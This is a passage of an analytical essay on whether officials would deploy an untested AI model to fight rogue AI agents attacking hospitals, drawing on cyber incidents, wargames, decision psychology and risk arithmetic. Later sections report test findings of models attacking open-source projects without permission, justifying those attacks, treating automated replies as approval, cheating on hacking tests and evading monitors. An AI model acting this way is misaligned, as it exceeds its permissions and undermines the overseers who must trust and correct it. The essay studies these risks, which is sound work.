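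If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those machines and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. The company has since begun to release such updates in stages. Even in a fast crisis, a minister would usually have time to try a remedy on one hospital for an hour before using it on forty. A trial like this would have exposed the fault in CrowdStrike's update, though not the problem with Welchia.

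### One file on a few hundred servers

The third case went well. In early 2021 hackers were using previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs email for organisations, to break into servers around the world. On many servers they left a web shell, a small file that lets an attacker send commands to the server later. Microsoft released patches on 2 March. The patches fixed the flaws but didn't remove web shells that were already there, so hackers could still have access to a server after an organisation had patched it.

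Most owners who learned of the problem removed the web shells themselves, but in April hundreds of servers in the United States still had them. Some owners probably didn't know the web shells were there or lacked the skill to find them. The FBI asked a federal court in Texas for permission to remove web shells without asking the owners first. After the court approved, agents connected to the web shells of one early hacking group, copied them as evidence, and sent each one a command to delete itself.

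The Justice Department announced on 13 April that the operation had succeeded. It also said that agents hadn't patched the servers or looked for other malicious software. The FBI then began notifying the owners, who still had to do that work.

Like Welchia, this operation used an existing hole to enter computers without the owners' consent and remove what an attacker had left. But the FBI's command deleted a single file in a known place and couldn't spread to another server. The FBI could test it on its own server and see everything it did. If the command had gone wrong, it would have affected a few hundred machines whose addresses the FBI already had.

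The FBI was also in less of a hurry. It acted almost six weeks after the patches came out, so it had time to see which owners would deal with the problem themselves and to explain the plan to a judge. The operation succeeded in removing web shells, although some people objected to the government changing private computers without warning, and it set a precedent that a later government could use less carefully.

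### Why some remedies stayed under control

| Remedy | Who agreed to it | What it could affect | What limited a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | The company's understanding of the attack | Staff could check its findings |
| Welchia | Nobody | Any vulnerable Windows computer it could reach | An expiry date months away |
| CrowdStrike's update | Customers, in advance | Windows machines running Falcon | Withdrawal after 78 minutes |
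| FBI operation | A federal judge | One group's web shells on hundreds of servers | The command deleted one known file |

Whether the owners gave permission doesn't explain how well these interventions went. CrowdStrike had permission and caused the most damage, while the FBI succeeded without it. Permission does help with recovery. CrowdStrike's customers knew whom to call and soon had instructions, while Welchia's victims had to work out what the program was and what it had done.

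Good intentions and hurry don't explain much about the outcomes either. Welchia's author seems to have wanted to help, and CrowdStrike certainly did. Hugging Face was in more of a hurry than CrowdStrike but got a better result.

The two remedies that worked could each do only one small thing. GLM-5.2 helped people read the evidence, and the FBI's command deleted a file. The two that failed had access to a huge number of machines, and their makers had no way to catch and correct a mistake before it spread. Even without knowing whether the new model is aligned, the minister can ask how many computers it could damage before anybody noticed, and whether technicians could then repair them without its help.

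However, a narrow remedy may not be enough. The FBI could leave the servers unpatched because the attack was mostly over. If the web shells had been copying themselves to new servers every hour, deleting one known file would have achieved little. The adviser could reasonably say that the narrow remedies worked because these problems were easier.

Four cases can't settle that, especially since they were chosen for their resemblance to the minister's decision. If narrow remedies failed half the time, there would still be a one-in-four chance that any two of them both worked, so the two successes are weak evidence that such remedies are safe. The failures are also easier to find than the successes, because companies send out hurried security fixes all the time and hardly anyone writes about the ones that work. An estimate of the danger of a quick fix based on Welchia and CrowdStrike alone would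 be far too high.

It's also hard to know how far the older cases apply to AI. Welchia and the CrowdStrike update followed fixed instructions, and technicians could examine them to see exactly what they would do. A capable model might notice that it was clogging a hospital's network and stop, which Welchia couldn't do. But it might also behave well at the first hospital because it recognised that it was in a trial, then behave differently at the others.

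## Would real officials accept the argument?

RAND has come close to putting the minister's question to real officials. In its Robot Insurgency exercise, players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet secretaries and agency heads who advise the president in a crisis. A cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody can say who did it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading around the world and have started taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

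*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, which began in spring 2025 and involved 50 players. Seventeen were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and similar organisations, so the results are partly evidence of what analysts think officials should do. The third run had one official among twelve players, while all eleven players in the fourth were officials.

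### What the players recommended

At first, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to stop China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. A few steps made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

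In every run, once players knew AI agents were responsible, they wanted to attack the agents but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. Some players in every run also argued that defending against AI attacks would probably require AI, and they wanted plans for developing and deploying it quickly. Smith and colleagues record no proposal to release a stronger model before anyone had finished testing it.

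This isn't good evidence that the players would have refused. Each run lasted two hours, the players hadn't prepared, and they discussed options that their fictional staffs had drawn up. The published scenario doesn't include a company with a new model to offer, so the players probably had no such offer to refuse.

Some of what they said suggests that they would at least have listened to the company. Many thought an effective response to the agents might be nearly impossible, and they doubted that the government could shut down the affected machines. They said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, even if it was itself disruptive, and they were prepared to discuss electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also noted that most AI talent is in private companies, and some wanted a way to bring those companies in fast.

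But their main requests were fairly mundane. They wanted a quick way to identify the attacker, backup systems for things like finance and health care, and a plan written before the crisis.

### Taking the company's word for it

If the company did call, officials would have trouble checking what it told them. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded its developer. The officials had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on the developer's account of the risks. Acting against the company also meant admitting that the government had failed to govern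 it properly.

The minister would depend on the company in the same way, with a worse conflict of interest. The company knows the most about how likely the new model is to cause a catastrophe, but it also gains the most if the minister thinks the chance is low. If the agents in the hospitals escaped from the same company, it has another reason to offer the model, because it would much rather help end the emergency than be known only for causing it.

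*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an American exercise in which officials also had to judge a company's claims. In the scenario, called Two Moonshots, China starts a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. A leading American company then says it has already built AGI and asks for government support.

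Players who thought the first country to get AGI would keep a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. This suggests that officials' existing beliefs about China may predict their answer to the minister's question better than any feature of the model. However, the players were deciding whether to support a company, which is very different from deciding whether to release its model into hospitals.

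### Games with an AI at the table

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, runs an exercise in which one person plays the AI and others play governments, companies and safety researchers. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in a session with about a dozen people. A dice roll decided that his AI would value its own survival above doing right by humanity. Each half-hour round represented a few months, and the AI became more capable as the game went on.

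In another session, the American companies' safety tests missed a power-seeking AI because they mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided. Later in that game, the players assumed that everyone important would be taking advice from AIs. A minister in that position couldn't be sure that the adviser recommending the new model had reached her view without an AI's influence. But nobody knows how persuasive a real AI would be, and in such games the players settle that by agreement.

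Facilitators of an older game, Intelligence Rising, ran 43 sessions between 2020 and 2024, usually with two teams playing governments and two playing technology companies. Races between the teams repeatedly caused trouble. But the facilitator had to decide, often on the spot, how safe an advanced AI turned out to be, so if a team gambled on an untested model, the result would mostly reflect the facilitator's beliefs about AI. The players also came largely from universities, think tanks and AI companies, so the game is weak evidence of how ministers would act.

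### What soldiers and politicians said

The US Army held the exercise that most resembles the minister's problem. In April 2026 it invited executives from 14 technology companies to discuss an imagined war in the Pacific in 2027, in which an enemy's AI repeatedly attacks American military networks and adapts to the defences faster than people can respond. According to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* (2026), Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said afterwards that just telling people to install fixes faster was unrealistic. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, wondered whether war might justify "a different risk appetite than in normal peacetime". Eubank's staff began working out when the Army might let AI agents act with less human involvement.

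A serving general accepts that people alone would be too slow, and a senior civilian is open to taking more risk in an emergency, but neither proposed using an untested model. The Army planned to choose tools that companies had already developed and have two cyber defence units test them. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that the command might try out new tools in cycles of 30 to 90 days before buying them. The Army was considering trials this long despite the urgency, so it probably wouldn't skip all testing in a single night unless the emergency was very severe.

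The companies giving this advice also had products to sell. They included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and CrowdStrike, whose faulty update had crashed millions of computers two years earlier. Two more asked not to be named. Booz Allen, a government contractor, also attended. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which Booz Allen published in August, calls for faster work on AI agents for both attack and defence. The advice may be correct, but nobody in the room seems to have had the job of explaining why the Army might not need the companies' products.

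Legislators also depend on the developers. In July, Defense One (2026) quoted Representative Michael McCaul as saying that his committee had received extensive briefings about the latest AI, particularly Anthropic's, and that China was three to five months behind, which he thought wasn't very long. A politician who believes this estimate has a reason to hurry, but would find it hard to check.

People who see an AI attack at first hand may still not want to release an AI of their own. That same month, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had members of Congress defend ports, railways and logistics software against an AI playing China. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how the members spread their defences widely and the AI kept moving to whatever they had left exposed. The organisers wanted the government to use such AIs for practice and for testing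 draft laws. For systems in real use, they recommended tight limits on what AI agents may do, tested ways of returning to an earlier model, and procedures for continuing by hand.

### What executives mean by more AI

Many people in the industry think AI is the best answer to rogue AI. In *The future is AI vs. AI*, Bomey and Sabin (2026) found executives, researchers and security professionals saying so in September, when researchers were looking into tens of thousands of AI security incidents. These people meant using AI to design restrictions, investigate incidents, stop rogue agents and build safer places to train models. This sounds similar to the argument of the minister's adviser, but none of these jobs necessarily requires a model stronger than the ones on sale, let alone an untested one.

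Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, announced free software for monitoring AI agents and quarantining them if necessary. Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on. An analyst quoted by Bomey and Sabin pointed out that running security agents alongside ordinary ones creates new computing work, so Nvidia benefits from both the agents and the effort to secure them.

Some people in the industry have argued for slowing down, which is harder to explain by self-interest. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* reports that in July OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to coordinate a slowdown of risky jumps in capability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. A company that had given such warnings in public would find it awkward to tell a minister that its untested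 model was probably fine, even if the warnings also served to advertise how powerful its models are.

Axios reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, and that Mythos later returned in a limited form with added safeguards. This is probably the best evidence that a real government will give up a powerful model because of its risks, even while some of its officials worry about China. But there was no emergency at the time, so officials could withdraw the model without leaving a hospital under attack.

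### How people choose when they expect to lose

None of these officials had watched the damage spread for a week while their own remedies failed. Psychologists have studied how people choose in similar situations, but mostly with hypothetical disasters.

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two responses to a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 students, 72% chose to save 200 for certain. Another 155 students read about the same two responses, described by the number of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Of these students, 78% chose the gamble.

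Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, called prospect theory, is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and each extra life makes less difference to them than the one before. In a version they published in 1992, the felt size of a gain or loss of *x* is proportional to *x* to the power of 0.88. Losing 400 people then feels like about 195 units, and losing 600 feels like about 278. A two-thirds chance of losing 600 comes to about 186, which is less painful than 195, so people gamble. Saving 200 people feels like about 106, and a one-third chance of saving 600 comes to only 93, so people take the certain gain. (This leaves out another part of the theory, about how people misjudge probabilities.)

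The adviser could use this framing effect without saying anything false. If forty hospitals are open, "we will lose six more hospitals if we wait" and "thirty-four hospitals will stay open if we wait" describe the same outcome, but the first makes the minister more inclined to gamble.

Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the framing experiment in 2014 with 36 groups and more than 6,000 people, and found an effect about half as large as the original. David Mandel argued the same year that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. The effect disappeared when he wrote "exactly 200". Precise figures may therefore make a minister less susceptible to framing, but they are rarely available on the first night of a crisis.

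The minister's choice also differs from the students'. In the disease problem, both options lead to the same number of deaths on average, and the gamble can't kill more people than the disease would. The untested model, however, could do more damage than the agents would have done. Waiting also isn't a certain loss, because the technicians might succeed, so an adviser who presents it as one makes the gamble look better than it is.

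Political experience doesn't seem to protect people from these effects. Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave decision problems to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to ordinary citizens. The politicians' willingness to take risks depended strongly on how the researchers worded the choice. They were also more inclined than the citizens to stick with whatever the researchers described as existing policy, and to keep putting resources into a project because they had already spent a lot on it. A preference for existing policy would help the argument for testing on the first night, but a week after deployment it would help the argument for leaving the model running, as would the money and reputation already committed to it.

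The kind of threat may matter as well as its size. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner (2001) found that fearful people tend to be pessimistic and avoid risks, while angry people tend to be more optimistic and take risks. People get angry with other people more easily than with software. A minister who believes that a foreign government attacked the hospitals might be more willing to deploy an untested AI than one who believes that AI agents escaped by accident. This is a guess, since Lerner and Keltner weren't studying ministers, but a worrying one, because a hasty deployment is most dangerous when another government might mistake it for an attack.

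### A rescue without a full rehearsal

Jimmy Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran is a real example of a leader gambling after months of failure. Iranian students had seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and 53 Americans were still captive the following April. Negotiations had made no progress, and Carter was months away from an election.

The rescue plan needed at least six working helicopters at a meeting point in the desert. Eight set off, but only five were usable when the mission had to continue, so Carter accepted his commanders' advice to abandon it. As the force was leaving, a helicopter hit a transport plane and eight servicemen died. Each part of the operation had gone through some testing, but a military review later found that the units involved, which had trained for months, had never held a full rehearsal together, partly to keep the plan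 secret.

In a 1992 article, the political scientist Rose McDermott used prospect theory to explain Carter's choice. She argues that he saw both the country and himself as having lost a great deal since November, which made him willing to accept a risky plan that might restore everything at once. Her explanation fits the facts, but so do others. Carter had turned down some options that were more likely to start a war, such as mining Iranian harbours. A leader whose judgement was not distorted might have made the same decision because he believed the rescue would probably work.

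Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, opposed the rescue and resigned over it. He thought patient negotiation would bring the hostages home, and it did, in January 1981. That outcome should make a minister wary of anyone who says the alternatives have run out, though it doesn't prove Vance was right to expect it in April 1980.

### Leaders with nothing left to lose

A leader can also gamble for purely selfish reasons, without misjudging anything. George Downs and David Rocke (1994) studied leaders who continue wars they are losing. A leader who will lose power after a moderate defeat may not have much more to lose from a terrible one. The public suffers the extra harm, so the leader has a reason to keep fighting in the hope of an unlikely victory. Downs and Rocke call this gambling for resurrection.

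Suppose the minister will lose office unless the hospitals recover by the end of the week. In the invented numbers below, a slow recovery does 1 unit of harm to the public and a catastrophe caused by the new model does 10.

| | Wait | Deploy the untested model |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals recover this week | 20% | 40% |
| Hospitals recover slowly | 80% | 45% |
| The new model causes a catastrophe | 0% | 15% |
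| Minister's chance of keeping office | 20% | 40% |
| Expected harm to the public | 0.80 units | 1.95 units |

Deploying the model doubles the minister's chance of keeping the job and more than doubles the expected harm. Training in clear thinking would not fix this, because the minister is reasoning correctly about how to stay in office rather than how to limit harm. The example assumes a minister who cares only about keeping the job. Most care about other things too, and most would not face prison or death after losing it. Hein Goemans, who has studied how wars end, argues that the temptation to gamble is strongest in partly repressive regimes, where leaders may face exile, prison or death even after a modest defeat.

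The same reasoning applies to the company. If its escaped agents have already done enough damage to bankrupt it, further damage by the new model would cost its owners little, while a successful rescue might save them. This incentive to deploy makes the company a very unreliable source for an estimate of the model's risk.

### What holds officials back

People often prefer harm that they allow to harm that they cause. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent it but would itself kill some children. Many people refused the vaccine even when it would kill far fewer children than the disease. Although the overall chance of death was the same, they were even more reluctant when told that the vaccine would kill only children in a particular risk group, and that a test could identify the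 group but wasn't available.

The minister has almost the same problem, because there are tests that might show whether the model is dangerous, but there's no time to run them all. Officials who react like Ritov and Baron's participants would refuse some deployments that would reduce the danger.

Other researchers have questioned how general this is. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb (2003) changed the way people gave their answers and found little sign of a bias against vaccinating. The preference can also reverse when things are already going badly. Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues (2002) described a football coach whose team had just lost a match. People thought he would feel more regret if he kept the same players and lost again than if he changed them and lost. A minister on the fifth day of failed repairs is a bit like that coach, so reluctance to act is likely to protect the public best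 on the first day and less on each day after.

Fear of blame usually makes officials cautious about new dangers. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger (1994) asked people whether to allow a drug that would help many patients but harm some. Participants who expected to have to justify their decision were less willing to allow the drug if it wasn't already on the market, and more inclined to delay or pass the decision to someone else. A minister who expects a public inquiry would have similar reasons to wait until the stronger AI has been tested. But Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that American voters reward politicians for spending on relief after a disaster and hardly at all for spending on preparation before it. Taking visible action immediately may therefore be safer for a politician's career than waiting, unless the action goes wrong.

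Armed forces have procedures for testing equipment, but they also have formal ways to bypass them. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires senior officials to review such weapons before the armed forces use them, but the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't cover cyber tools, so a hunter/killer AI might not need the review at all.

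Commanders sometimes use unfinished systems in war. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Air Force sent both prototypes of the E-8, a radar plane that wasn't due to enter regular service for years. They flew 49 missions and were very useful for tracking Iraqi vehicles. An official might cite them in favour of deploying the new model. But the E-8's job was to collect and relay information about what was on the ground. If its radar had failed, the army would have been no worse off than without the plane, unless commanders had acted on false readings.

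Agreement among advisers can speed up a doubtful decision. In March 1976, after a new strain of swine flu had killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, President Gerald Ford asked a group of leading scientists whether to vaccinate the whole country. None of them objected. According to Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), he offered to see anyone with doubts in private, and nobody came. No pandemic followed, and officials stopped the programme in December after some recipients had developed a rare paralysing illness. By then, more than 40 million Americans had received the vaccine.

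The vaccine had been through trials, so Ford wasn't betting on something untested. But because the scientists agreed, he had very little room to say no. Officials had also combined the decisions to make the vaccine and to use it, which they could have taken separately. Carter, on the other hand, went ahead with the rescue despite Vance's objection. One dissenter may not be enough, particularly if the others meet without him, as they did when Carter first approved it while Vance was on holiday.

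### Who would say yes?

No published exercise or experiment seems to have given officials the minister's exact choice, so any answer is an inference from this indirect evidence.

Most officials would probably refuse on the first night if they still had a tested model to try. The American and European exercises suggest that they would spend that night trying to find out who was attacking and what they could disconnect. Career officials and regulators would be the hardest to persuade, since they would have to defend the decision afterwards and would get little credit if it worked. Military cyber commanders would probably be quick to give AI tools more freedom, but would want to try the new model on a small unit first.

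The official most likely to agree is a head of government several days into a crisis, with deaths being shown on television, the tested tools having failed in public, and an election or a revolt coming. Such a leader would be more likely to agree if they believed a rival state was behind the attack, or if their advisers all said the same thing. Agreement seems quite plausible under those conditions, some of which, such as the coming election, have nothing to do with whether the model is safe. Officials are less likely to agree if the harm builds slowly or if nobody can show that the new model does something the old ones can't.

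Real officials may never face the question so clearly, however. The officials in these exercises were already asking for AI defences, fast deployment and less human involvement, all of which are easier to accept than an untested model. An official could agree to each separately, and then find that only the model with three weeks of tests left can do what everyone has approved.

RAND could learn much more with little extra work. It has run hundreds of these simulations, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page, and Smith and colleagues already plan to repeat Robot Insurgency with more carefully developed options. One of those options could be a company's offer of a stronger, untested model. RAND could also tell half the groups that China was behind the attack and the other half that a rogue AI was, to see whether this changed their answers.

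## Where does the reasoning fail?

A leader who agrees to deploy the model on the fifth day of a crisis may be right, but the decision relies on a risk estimate made for ordinary times. The adviser put the model's chance of causing a catastrophe at 10%, which made it worth deploying because the break-even risk was about 18%. If the agents in the hospitals are rogue AIs, their escape is evidence about how safely companies make AI models, and the minister should revise the 10% estimate before using it.

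### What one rogue model implies about the next

Suppose that a company's methods for training and checking its models are either sound, in which case 2% of its models are dangerous, or unsound, in which case 50% are. Before the crisis, the minister thinks there is an 80% chance that the methods are sound. The chance that the company's next model is dangerous is then:

0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.116, or about 12%

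Then one of the company's models goes rogue. Unsound methods account for 0.100 of that 0.116, so the chance that the methods are unsound rises from 20% to about 86%. The chance that the next model is dangerous becomes:

0.14 × 0.02 + 0.86 × 0.50 = 0.43, or 43%

The new model's risk was below the break-even level before the crisis and is now more than twice that level, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

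The adviser might reply that the company had a good record until this week. That matters a great deal. If the company had already deployed five models without trouble, the same calculation gives only about 11% after the sixth goes rogue, because unsound methods would be very unlikely to produce five good models in a row. A clean record is weaker evidence if the company has changed its methods, or if nobody would have noticed the trouble. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into said they hadn't noticed the intrusion.

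She could also point out that a dangerous model doesn't always cause a catastrophe. The rogue AI agents that attacked Hugging Face did little damage. If only one dangerous model in three would cause a catastrophe in the hospitals, the risk falls from 43% to about 14%, and deploying is worthwhile again. This is a good reply, but she'd need a reason to believe the one-in-three figure.

The company will probably say that it has found and fixed the fault. Christiano, who used to lead safety work at CAISI and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, doubted such fixes in a series of lectures after the Hugging Face attack. He argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks that nobody can yet count on any of the available remedies. He is more worried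 than most, and admits that any number he puts on the danger is subjective. Still, an untested fix made in three days during a crisis deserves less trust than the fixes he was discussing.

### Someone else's model

The minister could try to avoid the problem by using a model from a different company. If that company has the same fault as the first, its next model is 43% likely to be dangerous, and if it doesn't, the figure stays at 12%. The overall risk reaches the break-even level when the chance of a shared fault is about 19%, so the minister would need to be about 81% confident that the two companies' problems are separate.

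Models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlation between their errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The paper suggests that the companies train on much of the same internet text, use similar human feedback and build similar systems. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which company made each model is a weak guide to whether two models will fail independently.

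However, these are mistakes about facts and forecasts. Two accountants who make the same arithmetic errors needn't both be embezzlers.

In 2026, UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs an agent took action on the live internet against real people or organisations without permission. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, and a human maintainer refused it. The two companies clearly had a related problem, though the counts are weak evidence of which had it worse unless each model had the same number of runs. In July, UK AISI also said that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). A minister who wants a model for hacking work would struggle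 to argue that the chance of a shared fault is below 19%.

If people are behind the attack, the crisis isn't evidence that anyone's models are misaligned, and the estimate can stay at 12%. The minister may not know whether people are behind it, but the same threshold still applies. Deploying the new model is a bad bet once there's more than about a one-in-five chance that the agents escaped from the company offering it.

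### Does a more capable model behave better?

The adviser's third claim is that a more capable model would succeed. That doesn't imply it would also be better at doing only what people ask, though it's easy to assume so.

UK AISI tested this in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, published 28 September 2026), which put three OpenAI models through a more realistic version of the simulated hacking exercises in Astra's system card. The researchers counted how often a model attacked open-source projects outside the exercise without being asked to. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

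These percentages don't measure how often Astra would do this in normal use. The researchers wrote scenarios they thought would provoke the behaviour, and they switched off the classifiers OpenAI uses to filter out harmful hacking. Astra couldn't reach any real system and often noticed signs of this, which may have made it bolder. The researchers looked for one kind of misbehaviour in a limited set of situations, and tested GPT-5.5 on fewer of them. Some of the gap between the models may also reflect hacking skill, since several runs ended when a model got stuck partway through an attack. Sol might have scored higher if it had been better at hacking.

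Even so, the way Astra justified its attacks is relevant to the hospital case. In its written reasoning, Astra said that the attacks were harmless, that nobody had explicitly forbidden them, or that it had no other option left. An AI chasing agents through a hospital network could soon be in a position to make all three arguments.

Clear instructions helped a lot. In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most in early trials, it carried out the most serious kind of attack in 26 of 50 runs. That fell to 4 of 49 when the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not on the list of what was allowed was off limits. But the minister would struggle to write such a list, because nobody knows where the agents will turn up next.

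In those ten scenarios, Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. An automated reply always told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so Astra behaved better in that one way. A technician who answered "no" might have stopped it, but the test didn't include one. In a crisis, an exhausted official approving forty requests an hour would provide little more protection than the automated reply.

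OpenAI has evidence that points the other way. In its simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, gives the numbers as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, so even Sol set off fewer than one warning per 700 tasks. But Socket adds that monitors flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for login credentials. Astra also did far better than Sol in OpenAI's experiment with planted targets.

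Both sets of results may be right. A newer model can behave better in an office and in one kind of hacking test, but worse in another that looks similar. The minister can therefore infer almost nothing from the model's greater ability about whether it would stay within bounds in the hospitals. Someone would have to test it on that kind of work.

A more capable model may also be harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning, which the company's monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. Nobody has shown that it would try this unprompted, but the minister's plan may well depend on a monitor of this kind.

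Finally, a model can be wrong about whether its surroundings are real. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, an outside partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Astra attacked some targets that it had earlier described as probably real. An attack by runaway agents on forty hospitals might look like another exercise to a model that has seen thousands of hacking exercises.

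### The new model against the best tested one

An adviser who compares deployment with doing nothing is using the comparison that makes the new model look best. On the earlier numbers, deploying it at once cuts the total risk from 30% to 23.5%. But a weaker, tested tool that removed only 30% of the original risk would cut the total further, to 21%, because it would add no new danger.

One of the adviser's two good replies is that a tested model isn't necessarily safe. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, took part in the Hugging Face attack alongside the unreleased research model, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. If the tested tool has even a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, its total risk is about the same as the untested model's.

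She also replies that the minister could use both tools. If they work independently, the new model halves the 21% that the tested one leaves, and the total falls to about 19.5%.

| Choice | Risk left from the agents | Risk added by the tools | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tool | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Untested model | 15% | 10% | 23.5% |
| Tested tool, if it is completely safe | 21% | 0% | 21% |
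| Tested tool, if it has a 3% risk of its own | 21% | 3% | 23.4% |
| Both, if they work independently and the tested tool is safe | 10.5% | 10% | 19.5% |
| Both, with half the extra benefit | 12.75% | 10% | 21.5% |

The last row matters because models often fail on the same problems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. Combining five of them by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. If the failures of the two hospital tools overlapped to a similar degree, adding the untested model would leave the minister slightly worse off than using the tested one alone.

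A new model can sometimes do what an older one can't. UK AISI spent months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt to break in. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in every completed run, typically in about 15 hours. It faced no human defenders, and a mistake in the network's set-up had made its task easier. A minister whose best tested model was Sol would have had a strong reason to want the newer one.

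But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, also succeeded in every run it completed. It took about 43 hours, so using the newest model instead would have saved a little over a day on this task. Zero Energy also measures the ability to attack rather than the defence the hospitals need.

If the attackers are people using an open-weight model, they are probably behind the defenders already. In 2026, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open-weight models, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier.

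### A crisis somebody made, or nobody understands

In many of the scenarios, the party offering the remedy had caused the crisis. A real minister would usually think this unlikely, but should be a little more suspicious once the offer is made. Suppose that one crisis in twenty is engineered to get a particular model deployed, and that the model is always offered in engineered crises and a quarter of the time in genuine ones. After an offer, the chance that the crisis is engineered is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25), or about 17%. If the model is certain to be dangerous when the crisis is engineered and has a 10% chance of being dangerous when it is genuine, the overall risk is about 26%, well above break-even.

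This calculation depends heavily on how companies normally behave. If they offer their best models in every crisis, an offer isn't evidence of anything, and the overall risk is 14.5%, still below break-even. AI companies already run and advertise programmes for defenders, so an offer of help wouldn't be very suspicious. It would be more suspicious if the company had the model ready before anybody outside knew about the attack, or refused to let a competitor look at the evidence.

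Honest confusion about the cause of an emergency is more likely than a plot. In late November 2026, an AI-assisted attack disabled many of the online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that millions of claimants still couldn't use many of these services on the fifth day, and that the government hadn't said who was responsible. Ministers may have known more than they said, but the public could only guess, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentioned that some might wonder whether rogue AI was behind such outages.

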